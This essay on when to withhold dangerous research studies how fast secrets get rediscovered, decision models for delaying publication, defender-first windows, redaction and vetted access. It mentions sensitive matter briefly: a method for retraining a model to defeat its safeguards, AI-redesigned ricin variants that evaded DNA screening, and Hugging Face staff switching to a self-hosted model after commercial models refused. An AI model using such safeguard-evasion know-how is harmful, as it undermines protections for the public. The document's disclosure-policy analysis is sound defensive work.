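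Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris found in *Taking Stock* (2017) that different people discovered the same flaw much more often. They examined about 4,300 flaws, mostly in web browsers and phone software. Between 15% and 20% had at least two independent discoverers within a year, and for Android the share reached 20% within 90 days.

Ablon and Bogart counted only flaws that became public, while Herr, Schneier and Morris counted repeat reports to the software's makers, some of whom pay for such reports. Neither study could count people who found a flaw and quietly used it, so both probably understate how often someone else knows the secret.

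An early case in AI is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce misleading text, so it released a small version first and larger ones in stages. The GPT-2 paper described the design, but OpenAI withheld the training data and code. On 22 August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University released their own version of the full-size model, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI released the original on 5 November. The main obstacle to copying GPT-2 was the cost of training, which delayed others by six months. Later leads have also been short. DeepSeek's R1, for example, came about four months after OpenAI's first o1 model.

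### Making an estimate

A simple model puts these influences together. Suppose n other groups could find the method, each finds it at a yearly rate r, and leaks happen at a yearly rate l. If the rates stay constant, the chance that the secret survives for t years is

e^(−(nr + l)t)

and it lasts 1/(nr + l) years on average.

The flaws Ablon and Bogart studied fit this pattern fairly well. If flaws stay secret for an average of 6.9 years, the formula predicts that a quarter become public within 2 years and a quarter stay secret for more than 9.6 years, close to what they measured. Their yearly figure of 5.7%, which they calculated differently, would imply a much longer average, so estimates like these are accurate only to within a factor of two or three.

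Suppose that ten groups each find the method at a rate of 5% a year, and that leaks add another 10% a year. The total rate is 0.6 a year, so the secret lasts 20 months on average. If an announcement raises the number of groups to 100, all equally able, the rate rises to 5.1 a year and the average falls to a little over two months. These inputs are invented, but they show how an announcement could shorten the life of a secret even if it revealed nothing about the method.

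The historical cases vary in ways that the formula would lead one to expect:

| Secret | Who could look for it | Did outsiders know it existed? | Clues in public | Time until rediscovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocks's encryption method | Few people | No | Hardly any | About 4 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | Few people | No | The finished cipher | About 16 years |
| GPT-2 | Anyone with skill and money | Yes | A paper on the design | 6 months |
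| Google's circuits | Few people, then more | From March 2026 | A paper with the key idea | 2 months after the announcement |

Four cases are too few to measure the effect of each factor. But both of the secrets that outsiders knew existed lasted half a year or less, so a team that wants to keep a finding secret for a long time should be very reluctant to announce that it is withholding one.

How long a finding stays secret also depends on what stops a rival from reproducing it. If the obstacle is money, as with GPT-2, the secret lasts until someone pays, and computing tends to get cheaper. If the obstacle is a missing idea, the delay is harder to predict, because the idea may occur to someone next week or to nobody for 16 years. If the work needs a specialised laboratory, few groups can try it, but the secret can still be short-lived once part of it is out, as the flu experts in Geneva warned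 about the H5N1 papers.

The leak rate depends on how many people know and what they gain by talking. GCHQ's staff were legally bound to secrecy and used to it. A university team has students who need publications and co-authors who may move to other institutions.

The university team should expect its retraining method to stay secret for only a short time, perhaps a few months, because the method takes few resources and many groups study how to defeat safeguards. Announcing the finding without the method would probably shorten that time.

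### Rediscovery when AI does the searching

All these cases come from a time when people did most of the searching. AI systems now solve open problems in large numbers, and *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) describes a time when "decades of mathematical research happen in weeks". In the formula, AI can raise n, because many more people can attempt a problem, and r, because each attempt is more likely to succeed.

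The effect is clearest in Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet. Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau, one of its maintainers, as saying that the project's private security list received two or three reports a week about two years earlier and five to ten a day by April 2026, most of them correct. Tarreau said the list was also getting duplicate reports from different people every day, which had never happened before. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* quotes new project documentation, which states that several researchers using AI tend to find the same bug at once, often on the same day.

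Linux developers now treat bugs found with AI as already public. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, called them "pretty much by definition not secret", according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list almost entirely unmanageable*. Valsorda (2026) likewise argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* that embargoes matter much less, because attackers can ask their own AI model instead of waiting for a disclosure.

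Comparisons of different search tools show much less duplication. The security company Echo had three AI models from different developers examine the same three open-source projects. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the models found 121 distinct potential issues. Only one issue appeared in all three models' results, 20 appeared in two models' results, and each of the other 100 appeared in just one's.

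These counts imply that an issue found by one model had, on average, about a 16% chance of being found by another given model. This is close to the rate Herr, Schneier and Morris reported in 2017 for a whole year of searching. If each further search by a different model independently had the same chance, four searches would give even odds of rediscovery. But some flaws are much easier to find than others, so the easy ones would be rediscovered sooner and the hard ones later.

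The overlap also depends on how it is measured. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compared Google's AI bug-finder with a fuzzer, a conventional tool that generates huge numbers of test programs to try to trigger a fault. Over six months, the AI system found 45 vulnerabilities in part of the Chrome browser and the fuzzer found 37, with a 25% overlap. Dedicated experiments found an overlap of about 60%. The simpler comparison gave a lower figure because it tends to miss shared discoveries. Echo's count may be too low for a similar reason.

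The Linux reports and Echo's results are compatible, because Torvalds was complaining about people who find the same things "with the same tools", while Echo compared different tools. If a popular model can find a flaw from an ordinary request, many people may find it within days. A flaw that took an unusual method to find may stay secret much longer, so a team should consider how it made its own discovery.

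New ideas may be harder for AI to rediscover than flaws in existing code. Google's announcement inspired a public contest, ECDSA.Fail, in which more than 100 people used AI agents to design more efficient circuits. By 26 July they had a circuit that could do the same job with fewer qubits (1,162) and fewer Toffoli gates (1.7 million) than either of Google's circuits. But Long, Pender and colleagues (2026), in *ECDSA.Fail*, found no record of any agent applying the key idea to this problem before Schrottenloher published it. After he did, the agents quickly implemented and refined it. They had little chance to find the idea first, though, because his paper came out days after the contest opened, when few people had joined.

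By October AI had produced a new idea for the same part of the attack. In *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models*, Gu, Kemeny and colleagues (2026) had language models propose circuits, which a separate program checked and scored. The models substantially improved on the best known circuits in seven of eight tasks. The eighth task was modular inversion, long the part of point addition that needed the most resources, and the models found a new design for it that made a previously impractical method workable. A team that withheld such a design today would have to expect others to use models to look for it too.

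In both projects, a computer could score each attempt with little computation, and the agents could retry without limit. Withheld findings of this kind are probably the easiest to rediscover. People can also use an AI model to get ideas about how a virus might change, but they still have to test those ideas in a laboratory, which slows rediscovery.

AI also makes hints more revealing. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises the argument of the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy, whose AI agents found an unpatched flaw from only a rough idea of what it was about. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, concludes from this that a rumour of a flaw is enough to find it. One case cannot establish that in general, but the possibility is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to warn the public of a flaw without helping attackers find it.

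In November 2026 AI helped to reveal the subject of a withheld paper. Anthropic had briefed many cryptographers on an unpublished, AI-discovered quantum attack on some of the systems meant to replace elliptic-curve cryptography. One of them, Charles Hoskinson, posted a hash of the paper's title so that he could later prove he had known it. A hash can't be reversed, but anyone can test a guess by hashing it and checking whether the result matches. Michael DeBono found the title this way with the help of two AI models. The title named the problems that the attack solves and indicated how fast it runs, but did not explain how it works. Aaronson saw no imminent threat, and could not understand why Anthropic had not released the paper as soon as rumours started.

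If an unreleased AI model makes a finding with little human help, the secret may last only until other people have a model of similar ability. Open-weight models are less than a year behind the leading closed ones, so a year is a reasonable first guess. The time could be much shorter if a competing laboratory already has such a model, or longer if nobody thinks to ask the right question.

A team that tests its manuscript on AI agents can also give them only what an announcement would reveal and see how often they work out the method. If they often succeed, withholding the method after an announcement would gain very little time. The team should run the agents on its own computers where possible, because sending a question to an outside service discloses a little of the finding.

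## Weighing publication now against waiting

The imaginary team can submit on Friday or hold the manuscript while someone checks how dangerous the method is. Waiting reduces the benefit of publishing and gives other groups time to release the method first, but it lets the team decide later whether to publish.

Economists worked out how to value waiting by studying decisions about land. A developer who builds on a wild valley cannot restore it, and later research may show that the valley was worth more undeveloped. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, introduced quasi-option value, which the OECD describes as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It arises only when the outcome is uncertain, the step is irreversible and there is a chance to learn more.

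### A two-step example

Suppose publishing brings a benefit of 5 now, or 4 after a year of review. The finding is dangerous with probability p, and publishing a dangerous finding causes harm of 100. The review shows whether the finding is dangerous, so a team that waits will publish only if it is safe.

Publishing now is worth 5 − 100p on average, and waiting is worth 4(1 − p). Waiting is better when

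4(1 − p) > 5 − 100p

which means when p is above 1/96, or about 1%.

| Chance that the finding is dangerous | Publish now | Never publish | Review for a year, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4.5 | 0 | 3.98 |
| 3% | 2 | 0 | 3.88 |
| 10% | −5 | 0 | 3.6 |

A team that considers only publishing now or never publishing would publish whenever p is below 5%. Between 1% and 5%, publishing immediately is a mistake, because reviewing the finding first is worth more. At 3%, a team that waited a year without learning anything and then published would get 1. With the review it would get 3.88, and the difference of 2.88 is the quasi-option value.

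*Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) shows that this value is never negative when information arrives over time, but it can be too small to justify waiting. At 0.5%, the review adds 0.48 and the delay loses 1, so the team should publish now. Irreversibility is a drawback to weigh against a step's benefits, and does not rule the step out. The paper also describes a common error in cost-benefit analysis, replacing an uncertain future with its average, which leaves out the value of learning. A committee makes this error if it multiplies likelihood by harm and then votes only on whether to publish.

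Now suppose there is an even chance that someone else will release the finding during the year, whatever the team does. If the finding is dangerous, waiting prevents the harm only half the time. Waiting is then worth 4(1 − p) − 50p, and the threshold rises to 1/46, or about 2.2%. If the chance of release by others is r, waiting is better when p is above

1/(96 − 100r)

The threshold is 17% when r is 90%, and waiting is never better once r reaches 95%. A secret that lasts 20 months on average has a 45% chance of getting out within a year, which gives a threshold of 2%. If an announcement cuts the average to two months, that chance rises above 99%, and the team is better off publishing immediately even if it knows the finding is dangerous.

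That last result is a reason to doubt the example, which ignores what defenders could do in the meantime. The result follows because the harm is nearly certain either way and publishing at least brings the benefit of 5. But if a private warning let defenders prevent a twentieth of the harm, the team would again do better to hold back a finding it knew was dangerous.

### What the example leaves out

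Few reviews are fully accurate. If the review catches only half of dangerous findings, and nobody else releases the finding, the threshold rises from 1% to 2.1%. If it catches all of them but also blocks one safe finding in ten, the threshold is about 1.5%. If the review gives the team no information, waiting is worse than publishing now at every value of p, though never publishing is still best when p is above 5%.

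Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argues that postponing a decision has value only if the decision maker will learn something and can still change course. A team that delays publication should therefore be able to name what it expects to learn and from whom, and wanting more time to think is a weak reason to hold a paper for a year.

The fall in benefit from 5 to 4 also combines very different losses. A team may lose credit for the discovery, which matters mostly to its members. But if defenders urgently need the warning, the paper might be worth only 1 after a year, which would make the threshold 4%. People who set these numbers for their own paper will be tempted to count benefits to their own careers as public benefits.

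Some information comes only from publishing. Fisher and Hanemann point out that an oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to learn whether there is oil offshore, but a biologist can study the medicinal uses of wild plants without anyone clearing the land. When only action can provide the information, the case for some action is stronger, but how much is justified depends on how little would provide it. Sharing with a few laboratories may be enough, as it was when researchers obtained samples of the botulinum strain and found that an existing antitoxin worked.

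A team could also postpone the review until better AI tools can help with it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines a similar choice for AI developers, who can pause for safety research now or later, when stronger models may make it more productive. Waiting is worthwhile only if the extra protection later outweighs both the protection lost before then and the added risk during the pause. This condition is usually hard to meet for a withheld paper, because its findings may not stay secret until the better tools arrive.

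### Commey's model of who is delayed

The two-step example treats everyone outside the team alike. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) separates attackers from defenders. Its model is about the release of open-weight AI systems, but much of the reasoning also applies to a withheld method that other people can rediscover.

Each group obtains a substitute for the withheld model at a constant yearly rate λ, so its chance of having one by time t is 1 − e^(−λt). The model also gives less weight to later years, using a discount rate ρ. Adding up the weighted time during which a group has a substitute, as a share of the whole future, gives

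λ/(λ + ρ)

The share of the discounted future in which a group has a substitute rises with λ, the rate at which the group finds one. Withholding therefore leaves adversaries with more access than defenders if and only if adversaries find substitutes faster. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, with a discount rate of 0.35. At these rates, adversaries have a substitute for 73% of the discounted future and defenders for 67%.

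Releasing the model gives it to both groups at once. If it is equally useful to both, release helps the group that is slower to find a substitute more. With the same rates, the chance of still lacking a substitute after a year is 39% for adversaries and 50% for defenders, so release helps defenders more. In another of Commey's cases, the rate is 1.5 for defenders and 0.2 for adversaries, and release helps adversaries about 3.7 times as much as defenders. If the model is five times as useful to adversaries, release can help them more even when they find substitutes four times as fast as defenders.

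Restrictions do sometimes delay defenders. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into part of the systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its staff asked commercial models to analyse the attack, but the models refused because the requests contained real attack commands. The staff completed the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model they ran themselves. One incident cannot establish how often this happens, and Commey does not use it to set the rates.

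Commey's model accounts for irreversible loss by subtracting a one-time expected loss from the value of any policy that releases the weights, separately from the benefits and harms that build up each year. If this loss is large enough, withholding is better however fast adversaries find substitutes. Even when a hostile state already has an equivalent AI model, release is better only if its net yearly gain exceeds the discount rate times the one-time loss. With Commey's figures of 0.35 and 0.38, the gain must exceed 0.133 a year in the model's units.

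The size of that loss is an input to the model, though, so someone who believes that release could lead to a catastrophe has to put a number on the loss first.

Commey compares four policies: controlled access, a defender-first window followed by public release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions. With the baseline inputs, a defender-first window of 1.72 years scores best, at −1.067. Releasing open weights immediately with safeguards scores nearly as well, at −1.112. Controlled access scores −1.459, and open weights with minimal restrictions score −1.955. Commey warns against treating 1.72 years as a recommendation because it is so close to the model's two-year limit on the window.

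The ranking of policies changes a good deal with the inputs. Commey tried 2,048 combinations of values for 13 inputs. Open weights with safeguards came first in 43.6% of them, the defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimal restrictions in 6.8%. Controlled access came first only 7.7% of the time when the input ranges were narrower, but 32.3% of the time when they were wider, almost level with open weights with safeguards at 33.4%. No data determine how wide the ranges should be, so these percentages are not probabilities that a policy is right.

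The benefits of release, the rare large losses that even a controlled model might cause, and opportunistic misuse affected the ranking at least as much as the speed of adversaries did. Reviewers who agree about how long a secret will last could therefore still disagree about publishing it. Opportunistic misuse comes from people who would abuse a public model but would not seek out a substitute. Controlled access ranked first in 2.5% of the cases in the lowest quarter of the range for such misuse, and in 38.2% of those in the highest quarter.

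### The chance that defenders finish in time

A defender-first window does its job if defenders put their protection in place before adversaries catch up and before the public release. Suppose defenders finish at a rate of μ a year and adversaries obtain a substitute at a rate of λ, independently of each other. The probability density of defenders finishing at time t is μe^(−μt), and the chance that adversaries still have nothing by then is e^(−λt). Multiplying these and integrating from the start of the window to the release at time τ gives

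μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The fraction is the chance that defenders would win a race with no time limit. The part in brackets is the chance that either side finishes before the window closes.

The table assumes that defenders take six months on average, so μ is 2. One column uses Commey's baseline rate for adversaries, and the other uses a mean of two months, roughly how long the method behind Google's quantum circuits stayed secret after the announcement.

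| Length of window | Adversaries take 13 months on average (λ = 0.95) | Adversaries take 2 months on average (λ = 6) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 26% | 18% |
| 6 months | 52% | 25% |
| 1 year | 64% | 25% |
| No limit | 68% | 25% |

Extending the embargo beyond six months achieves almost nothing against fast adversaries. Doubling the defenders' speed raises their chance of success under a one-year embargo from 25% to 40%. A team facing fast adversaries should therefore focus on helping defenders act, for example by testing fixes with them, instead of arguing for a longer embargo. For the same reason, Commey suggests tying release to milestones such as tested patches and protected systems.

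Some evidence exists on the adversaries' rate for AI models. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that leading open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier on cybersecurity tests. If adversaries took that long on average, defenders would succeed in a one-year window between 40% and 53% of the time. But Commey points out that the gap between release dates does not measure how long an attacker needs to obtain a model and use it.

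The formula also assumes that attackers and defenders progress steadily and independently. But a new open-weight model can give every attacker a substitute on the same day, and a leak from one of the chosen defenders would end the head start at once. Protection is also rarely complete on a single date; some hospitals, for example, will install a patch this week and others next year.

### The best delay for software flaws

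In Commey's formula the defenders' speed is fixed, so a longer window never lowers their chance of success. But software makers may work more slowly if they have more time. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, therefore treat the protected period before disclosure as affecting how fast the maker produces a patch and how good the patch is. According to *The Oracle's Gambit*, they found that the best deadline is long enough for the maker to write a patch and short enough to make it hurry. The industry settled on 90 days, with a possible 30-day extension.

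The faster the adversaries, the more likely it is that the pressure of a short deadline is worth the lost time. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a three-month deadline makes the software maker work twice as fast as a one-year deadline would, so μ is 4 instead of 2. If adversaries take two months on average, the shorter deadline raises the chance of success from 25% to 37%. If they average 13 months, it lowers the chance from 64% to 57%.

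Canann (2019), in *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, models a hacker who can search for unknown flaws or exploit flaws that updates reveal. Disclosure can be the best policy only when searching takes little effort. A hacker who would attack anyway gains little from the update, and the update protects everyone who installs it. AI tools make searching easier, which in this model favours disclosing software flaws, provided that enough users still install the updates.

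The 90-day norm is a poor default when nobody can make a fix, as with the imaginary team's retraining method. A delay still postpones the harm and gives the team time to learn, but no patch will be ready when it ends.

*The Oracle's Gambit* also has its own model, in which an AI company chooses how long to give defenders a new AI system before releasing it to everyone else. An attacker only has to find a flaw and write an exploit, while a defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. The paper estimates that, when both sides have Claude Mythos Preview, an attacker needs about 7 weeks on average and a defender needs about 10 to ship a patch. It allows another 9 weeks for installation. If attackers have only the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, they need nearly 12 weeks, and defenders usually ship first.

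The best head start in that model is 168 days when there are two flaws to fix, and about half that when there is one. Commey's 1.72 years is nearly four times as long as the 168 days. Both lengths depend on how much harm delay does, which nobody has measured, and the estimates of what each AI model can do came from GPT-5.1 playing five different security experts. *The Oracle's Gambit* found some head start better than none in at least 80% of its simulations for every pair of models it tested. That is reasonable support for having a head start, but neither paper is good evidence for a particular number of days.

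### When the probability of catastrophe is a guess

All these calculations rank options by expected value, the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. This method can handle uncertainty about the probability. If a team thinks p is equally likely to be 0.1% or 5%, it should use the average, 2.55%, which is well above the 1% threshold. A team that asks only whether the finding is probably harmless will miss that the average exceeds the threshold.

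The method becomes much less useful as the worst outcome grows. In the two-step example without rivals, the threshold for p is 1/(harm − 4). If the harm is 100,000 instead of 100, waiting is better whenever p is above 0.001%. No panel of experts can tell 0.001% from 0.0001%, so the answer depends on a number that nobody knows even roughly. Anyone who can imagine a large enough disaster could also use the calculation to delay almost any paper.

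There is also an objection from the other side. Suppose that journals publish 100 papers, each with an independent 1% chance of being dangerous. With the figures in the original example, each paper is worth 4 on average, so the total is 400 and publishing them all looks worthwhile. Yet there is a 63% chance that at least one is dangerous. If the harm is a wave of computer break-ins, the other papers might well make up for it. If it is a pandemic, many people would deny that any number of useful papers could compensate. Better estimates of p would not resolve this disagreement, because it is about values.

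An alternative is to ignore probabilities and choose the option with the least bad worst case. In the original example, the worst result of publishing now is −95 and the worst result of waiting is 0, so this rule favours waiting even if the chance of danger is one in a billion. Once others might release the finding, the worst result of waiting becomes −100, and the rule favours publishing now even if danger is likely. The rule is a bad guide to catastrophes because a difference of 5 between the worst results is enough to reverse its recommendation.

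Comparing regrets works better here. The regret of an option is how much worse it turns out than the best choice would have been with hindsight. The regret from waiting is at most 5, while the regret from publishing can be 95, so waiting has the smaller maximum regret with or without rivals. But this rule also leaves out how likely the danger is, and it would delay many harmless papers if someone could describe a disaster for each.

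Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, use worst-case reasoning more sparingly. They study a regulator and a firm expanding a technology that nobody can scale back. The firm may know more than the regulator, and may gain more from success or lose less from failure than society does. The regulator does not know how the firm learns or exactly what it wants, so it looks for the policy with the best guaranteed result across those possibilities. That policy is a cap on how far the technology may go by each date. The regulator sets the cap where it would stop if it controlled the technology itself, and revises it as evidence comes in.

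The firm can go more slowly than the cap allows. Since it is more willing than society to take risks, any reason it finds sufficient for holding back is sufficient for society too. The regulator still uses ordinary probabilities to judge whether the technology is dangerous, and uses worst-case reasoning only for the firm's knowledge and motives.

A university could treat its researchers the same way. It would set the earliest release date it would choose on its own evidence, let the authors delay further if they wished, and move the date as it learned more. The comparison is loose, because publishing a paper is more abrupt than expanding a technology. But it suggests a sensible way for the institution to guard against the authors' enthusiasm without assuming the worst about every finding.

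A team can also calculate the value of p above which waiting is better, then ask whether p could plausibly be that high. Suppose that the imaginary team's method would stay secret for four months on average, that the benefit of 5 shrinks steadily by 1 a year, and that the review reveals the truth. Waiting six months for the next conference is then better than publishing now if p is above about 2.8%. For a one-month review, the threshold is about 0.1%.

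The team knows that the retrained model gives competent help, but it does not know how many people could turn that help into a weapon, and trials of AI assistance for beginners have had mixed results. It might put p anywhere from 0.5% to 20%. That whole range is above 0.1%, so the team should miss Friday's deadline and spend the month on a review. The range extends from below 2.8% to above it, so the team should decide after the review whether to wait the full six months. It does not have to wait for the next conference, because it can post a preprint on any day.

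## Releasing part of a finding through redaction, vetted access or advance warning

If a month's review shows that the imaginary team's method is dangerous, the team can still release part of its work. It could publish the paper without the method, give the full version only to approved readers, brief defenders before everyone else, or warn the public that a problem exists without describing it. Each option leaves someone in control of the withheld information, so the team also has to decide who that is and what would end the restriction.

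### Redaction until a countermeasure exists

A redacted paper makes the finding public but leaves out the part of the method or data that would most help an attacker. The authors usually keep the missing part. The 2013 botulinum team planned to release its toxin's genetic sequence once a working antitoxin existed.

By 2015 researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had shown that the toxin was a hybrid of two known types and that an existing antitoxin could neutralise it. The sequence is now public, but withholding it had slowed the work needed to meet the condition for its release.

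A team can reduce this problem by immediately giving the full data to laboratories that could build the countermeasure. It should also set a date for outsiders to review the redaction, because a countermeasure may never come. The imaginary team, for example, might never get a complete fix.

Redaction also works only if readers cannot work out what was removed. Nobody could deduce a toxin's sequence, a long string of letters, from the rest of a paper. But the flu experts who met in Geneva in 2012 thought a knowledgeable scientist could reconstruct what editors removed from the H5N1 papers. Computational methods can be even easier to reconstruct, since AI agents have matched a commercial molecule-design tool using only its abstract and training data. Leaving out the code for such work might delay a capable reader by no more than a day.

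### Vetted access and the Paraphrase Project

Companies that make DNA to order use software to compare each order with the sequences of known toxins and pathogens and flag suspicious matches. In late 2023, while preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, wondered whether freely available AI tools could redesign a toxin so that the software would miss it. His question led to a two-year confidential project, which he describes in Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*.

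Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* likens the redesign to paraphrasing a sentence. The AI tool changes many of the amino acids that make up a protein while trying to preserve its shape and active parts. Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann, a scientist at Microsoft, generated thousands of variants of the poison ricin. Two large DNA suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, helped them test the variants against existing screening software, which did not detect them. Nobody made the proteins, so the test could not show how many would have been poisonous.

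The team then had to decide whom to tell. Jacob Beal of RTX BBN Technologies, which makes screening software, had joined the project to build the repair. He and his colleagues reasoned that anyone with the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours was already close enough to the problem to include. Such a person would learn little from a briefing and might be able to help. However, the rule doesn't account for motives, and it carries the usual attention hazard, because a skilled person who had never thought of the idea could learn a great deal from hearing it.

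For ten months the team worked confidentially with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers to improve detection. It borrowed its procedure from computer security and withheld the paper until companies had widely adopted the patches.

*Science* published the paper on 2 October 2025. Before the patches, screening tools could not reliably detect the redesigned sequences. Afterwards they caught, on average, 97% of the variants that a computer analysis had rated most likely to keep working. The patches don't help with suppliers that don't screen their orders, but they improved screening greatly, and defenders had them before potential attackers could read the paper.

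Even after the patches, the paper's methods and the failures it described could guide someone looking for further gaps, so Microsoft consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts about what to include. Some wanted full openness so that other scientists could repeat the work and build on it, while others wanted to withhold more. The team published the paper but placed the sensitive data and code with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit.

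IBBIS holds the material in tiers by hazard, from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to the most critical software. Applicants give their identity, affiliation and intended use of the material. A committee of biosecurity experts then judges whether they are legitimate scientists doing relevant research. Before receiving anything, those who pass sign an agreement tailored to their case that includes a promise not to disclose the material.

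Microsoft also planned for the scheme to outlast its founders. Under the terms, IBBIS can declassify material when the risk subsides, and another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS could not continue. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for storage, distribution and running the programme in perpetuity, copying the funding of a hundred-year study of AI at Stanford University. If Microsoft had given an annual grant instead, its later management could have ended the scheme by not renewing it.

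Microsoft believes that no leading scientific journal had formally endorsed tiered access for an information hazard before. The arrangement avoided many of the problems that defeated the plan for the H5N1 papers, because the team had two years to prepare, needed to distribute only computer files and could let one organisation decide who got access.

There seem to be no published figures on how many people have applied to IBBIS, how many it has refused or what approved users have done with the data. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether the committee is careful or whether the scheme is so burdensome that few researchers apply. A yearly count of applications and refusals would reveal nothing hazardous and would help other teams decide whether to adopt the scheme.

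Every approval also adds a person who could leak the material. Suppose that each user has a 0.5% chance per year of leaking it through theft, carelessness or intent. The chance of a leak within a year is then about 10% with 20 users and about 39% with 100. Tiers reduce this risk if most applicants need only the less hazardous material. A signed promise gives IBBIS grounds to act against someone who breaks it, but IBBIS can't undo the leak.

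A skilled reader could also produce new variants without relying on a leak or applying for access, because the study's design tools are open source and the published paper explains the general idea. IBBIS mainly withholds ready-made material from people who could not easily produce it themselves. This group will shrink as AI tools improve, so the case for keeping some tiers closed may weaken even though the material remains just as hazardous.

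### Briefing defenders before the public

In a defender-first window, the finder and the people it has briefed keep the finding secret until an agreed date or until a fix is ready.

Anthropic used such a window in the summer of 2026 for an attack on HAWK. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way to verify who sent a message. It is a candidate in a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) contest for signature schemes that would withstand quantum computers. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), HAWK had survived two years of expert review before the model Claude Mythos Preview found the attack in about 60 hours of work, for roughly $100,000.

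The attack halves HAWK's effective key size. Breaking the smallest version would take about 2^38 steps instead of 2^64, which is 67 million times fewer, though larger keys remain impractical to break. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June, and it also sent advance copies to the US government and to companies. On 28 July it published the whole method with demonstration code and notified NIST's public mailing list at the same time.

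Full publication was easy to justify because nobody was using HAWK yet, so an attacker had nothing to gain from the method. NIST runs its contest to find such weaknesses before anyone depends on a scheme. The designers could restore the lost security by doubling the key size, although that would remove much of HAWK's appeal.

The same post announced several attacks without giving the details. One breaks a weakened version of LEA, a cipher for low-power devices, in under an hour on a desktop computer. The weakened version uses 13 rounds of scrambling instead of 24. Anthropic named the cipher but withheld the method because it was still checking the results. The model had found another attack, on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES, in a week, but two Anthropic researchers had needed nearly a month to gain confidence in it. So private checking can also prevent false alarms, and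 it becomes more necessary as AI systems produce results faster than people can verify them.

A period of restricted release can apply to an artefact as well as a paper. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its model Mythos Preview because it was so good at hacking. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. On 9 June it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

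This gave the chosen defenders roughly two months. *The Oracle's Gambit* allows more than twice that for shipping and installing a patch, so the window would have been too short if Fable 5 had given everyone the same help with hacking. Fable 5's safeguards in effect extended the window for as long as they held. Epoch AI, a research group, concluded in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. If so, keeping Mythos from attackers may have mattered more than giving it to defenders, who mostly need to find and fix flaws.

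Anthropic's next cryptographic results concerned ML-KEM and ML-DSA, NIST standards that organisations had already begun to adopt. Both rely on the apparent difficulty, even for quantum computers, of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. On 16 November, Anthropic sent a set of papers about lattices to several cryptographers in the newly formed Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) appeared on 30 November, the day Anthropic published the papers.

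The two standards use structured lattices, whose algebraic pattern makes the cryptography more efficient. Anthropic's attack uses a quantum computer to exploit that pattern. If the lattice has a fixed number of components, each of size n, the attack's running time grows roughly as n raised to a multiple of log n. This is much slower than exponential growth, so making the components larger adds far less security than cryptographers had believed.

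However, ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and gain strength by adding more components. CIRG estimated that even against their smallest versions, the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, vastly more computation than earlier attacks that are already infeasible. It expected the attack to improve soon, but could not say whether the improvements would make any real system easier to break.

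CIRG therefore advised organisations to continue moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the old systems with far fewer resources. It recommended using the highest security level each application can support, combining schemes with different mathematical foundations, and designing systems so that operators can replace a scheme quickly. Other papers in the set strengthened the case for unstructured lattices, which are less efficient but may have fewer weaknesses for attackers to exploit.

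Because of the two-week review, the public could read an independent assessment on the day of release. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, confirmed a day later that the attack does not break lattice-based cryptography. The review did not prevent alarm, though. The main paper's title had leaked beforehand, and Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, describe a backlash from security experts, who pointed out that practical quantum computers were still years away. A panel like CIRG can also assess only what the companies choose to send it.

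### The US warning of 2 December 2026

In its July post, Anthropic asked what researchers should do if an AI model found weaknesses in cryptography that people already relied on. This had happened by 2 December, when the NSA, the White House's cyber office and CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The announcement did not include a method. Sabin (2026) noted in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that the NSA identified neither the companies nor the algorithms.

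The NSA told the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the call the same day. Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptography researcher at Florida Atlantic University, called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare" (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

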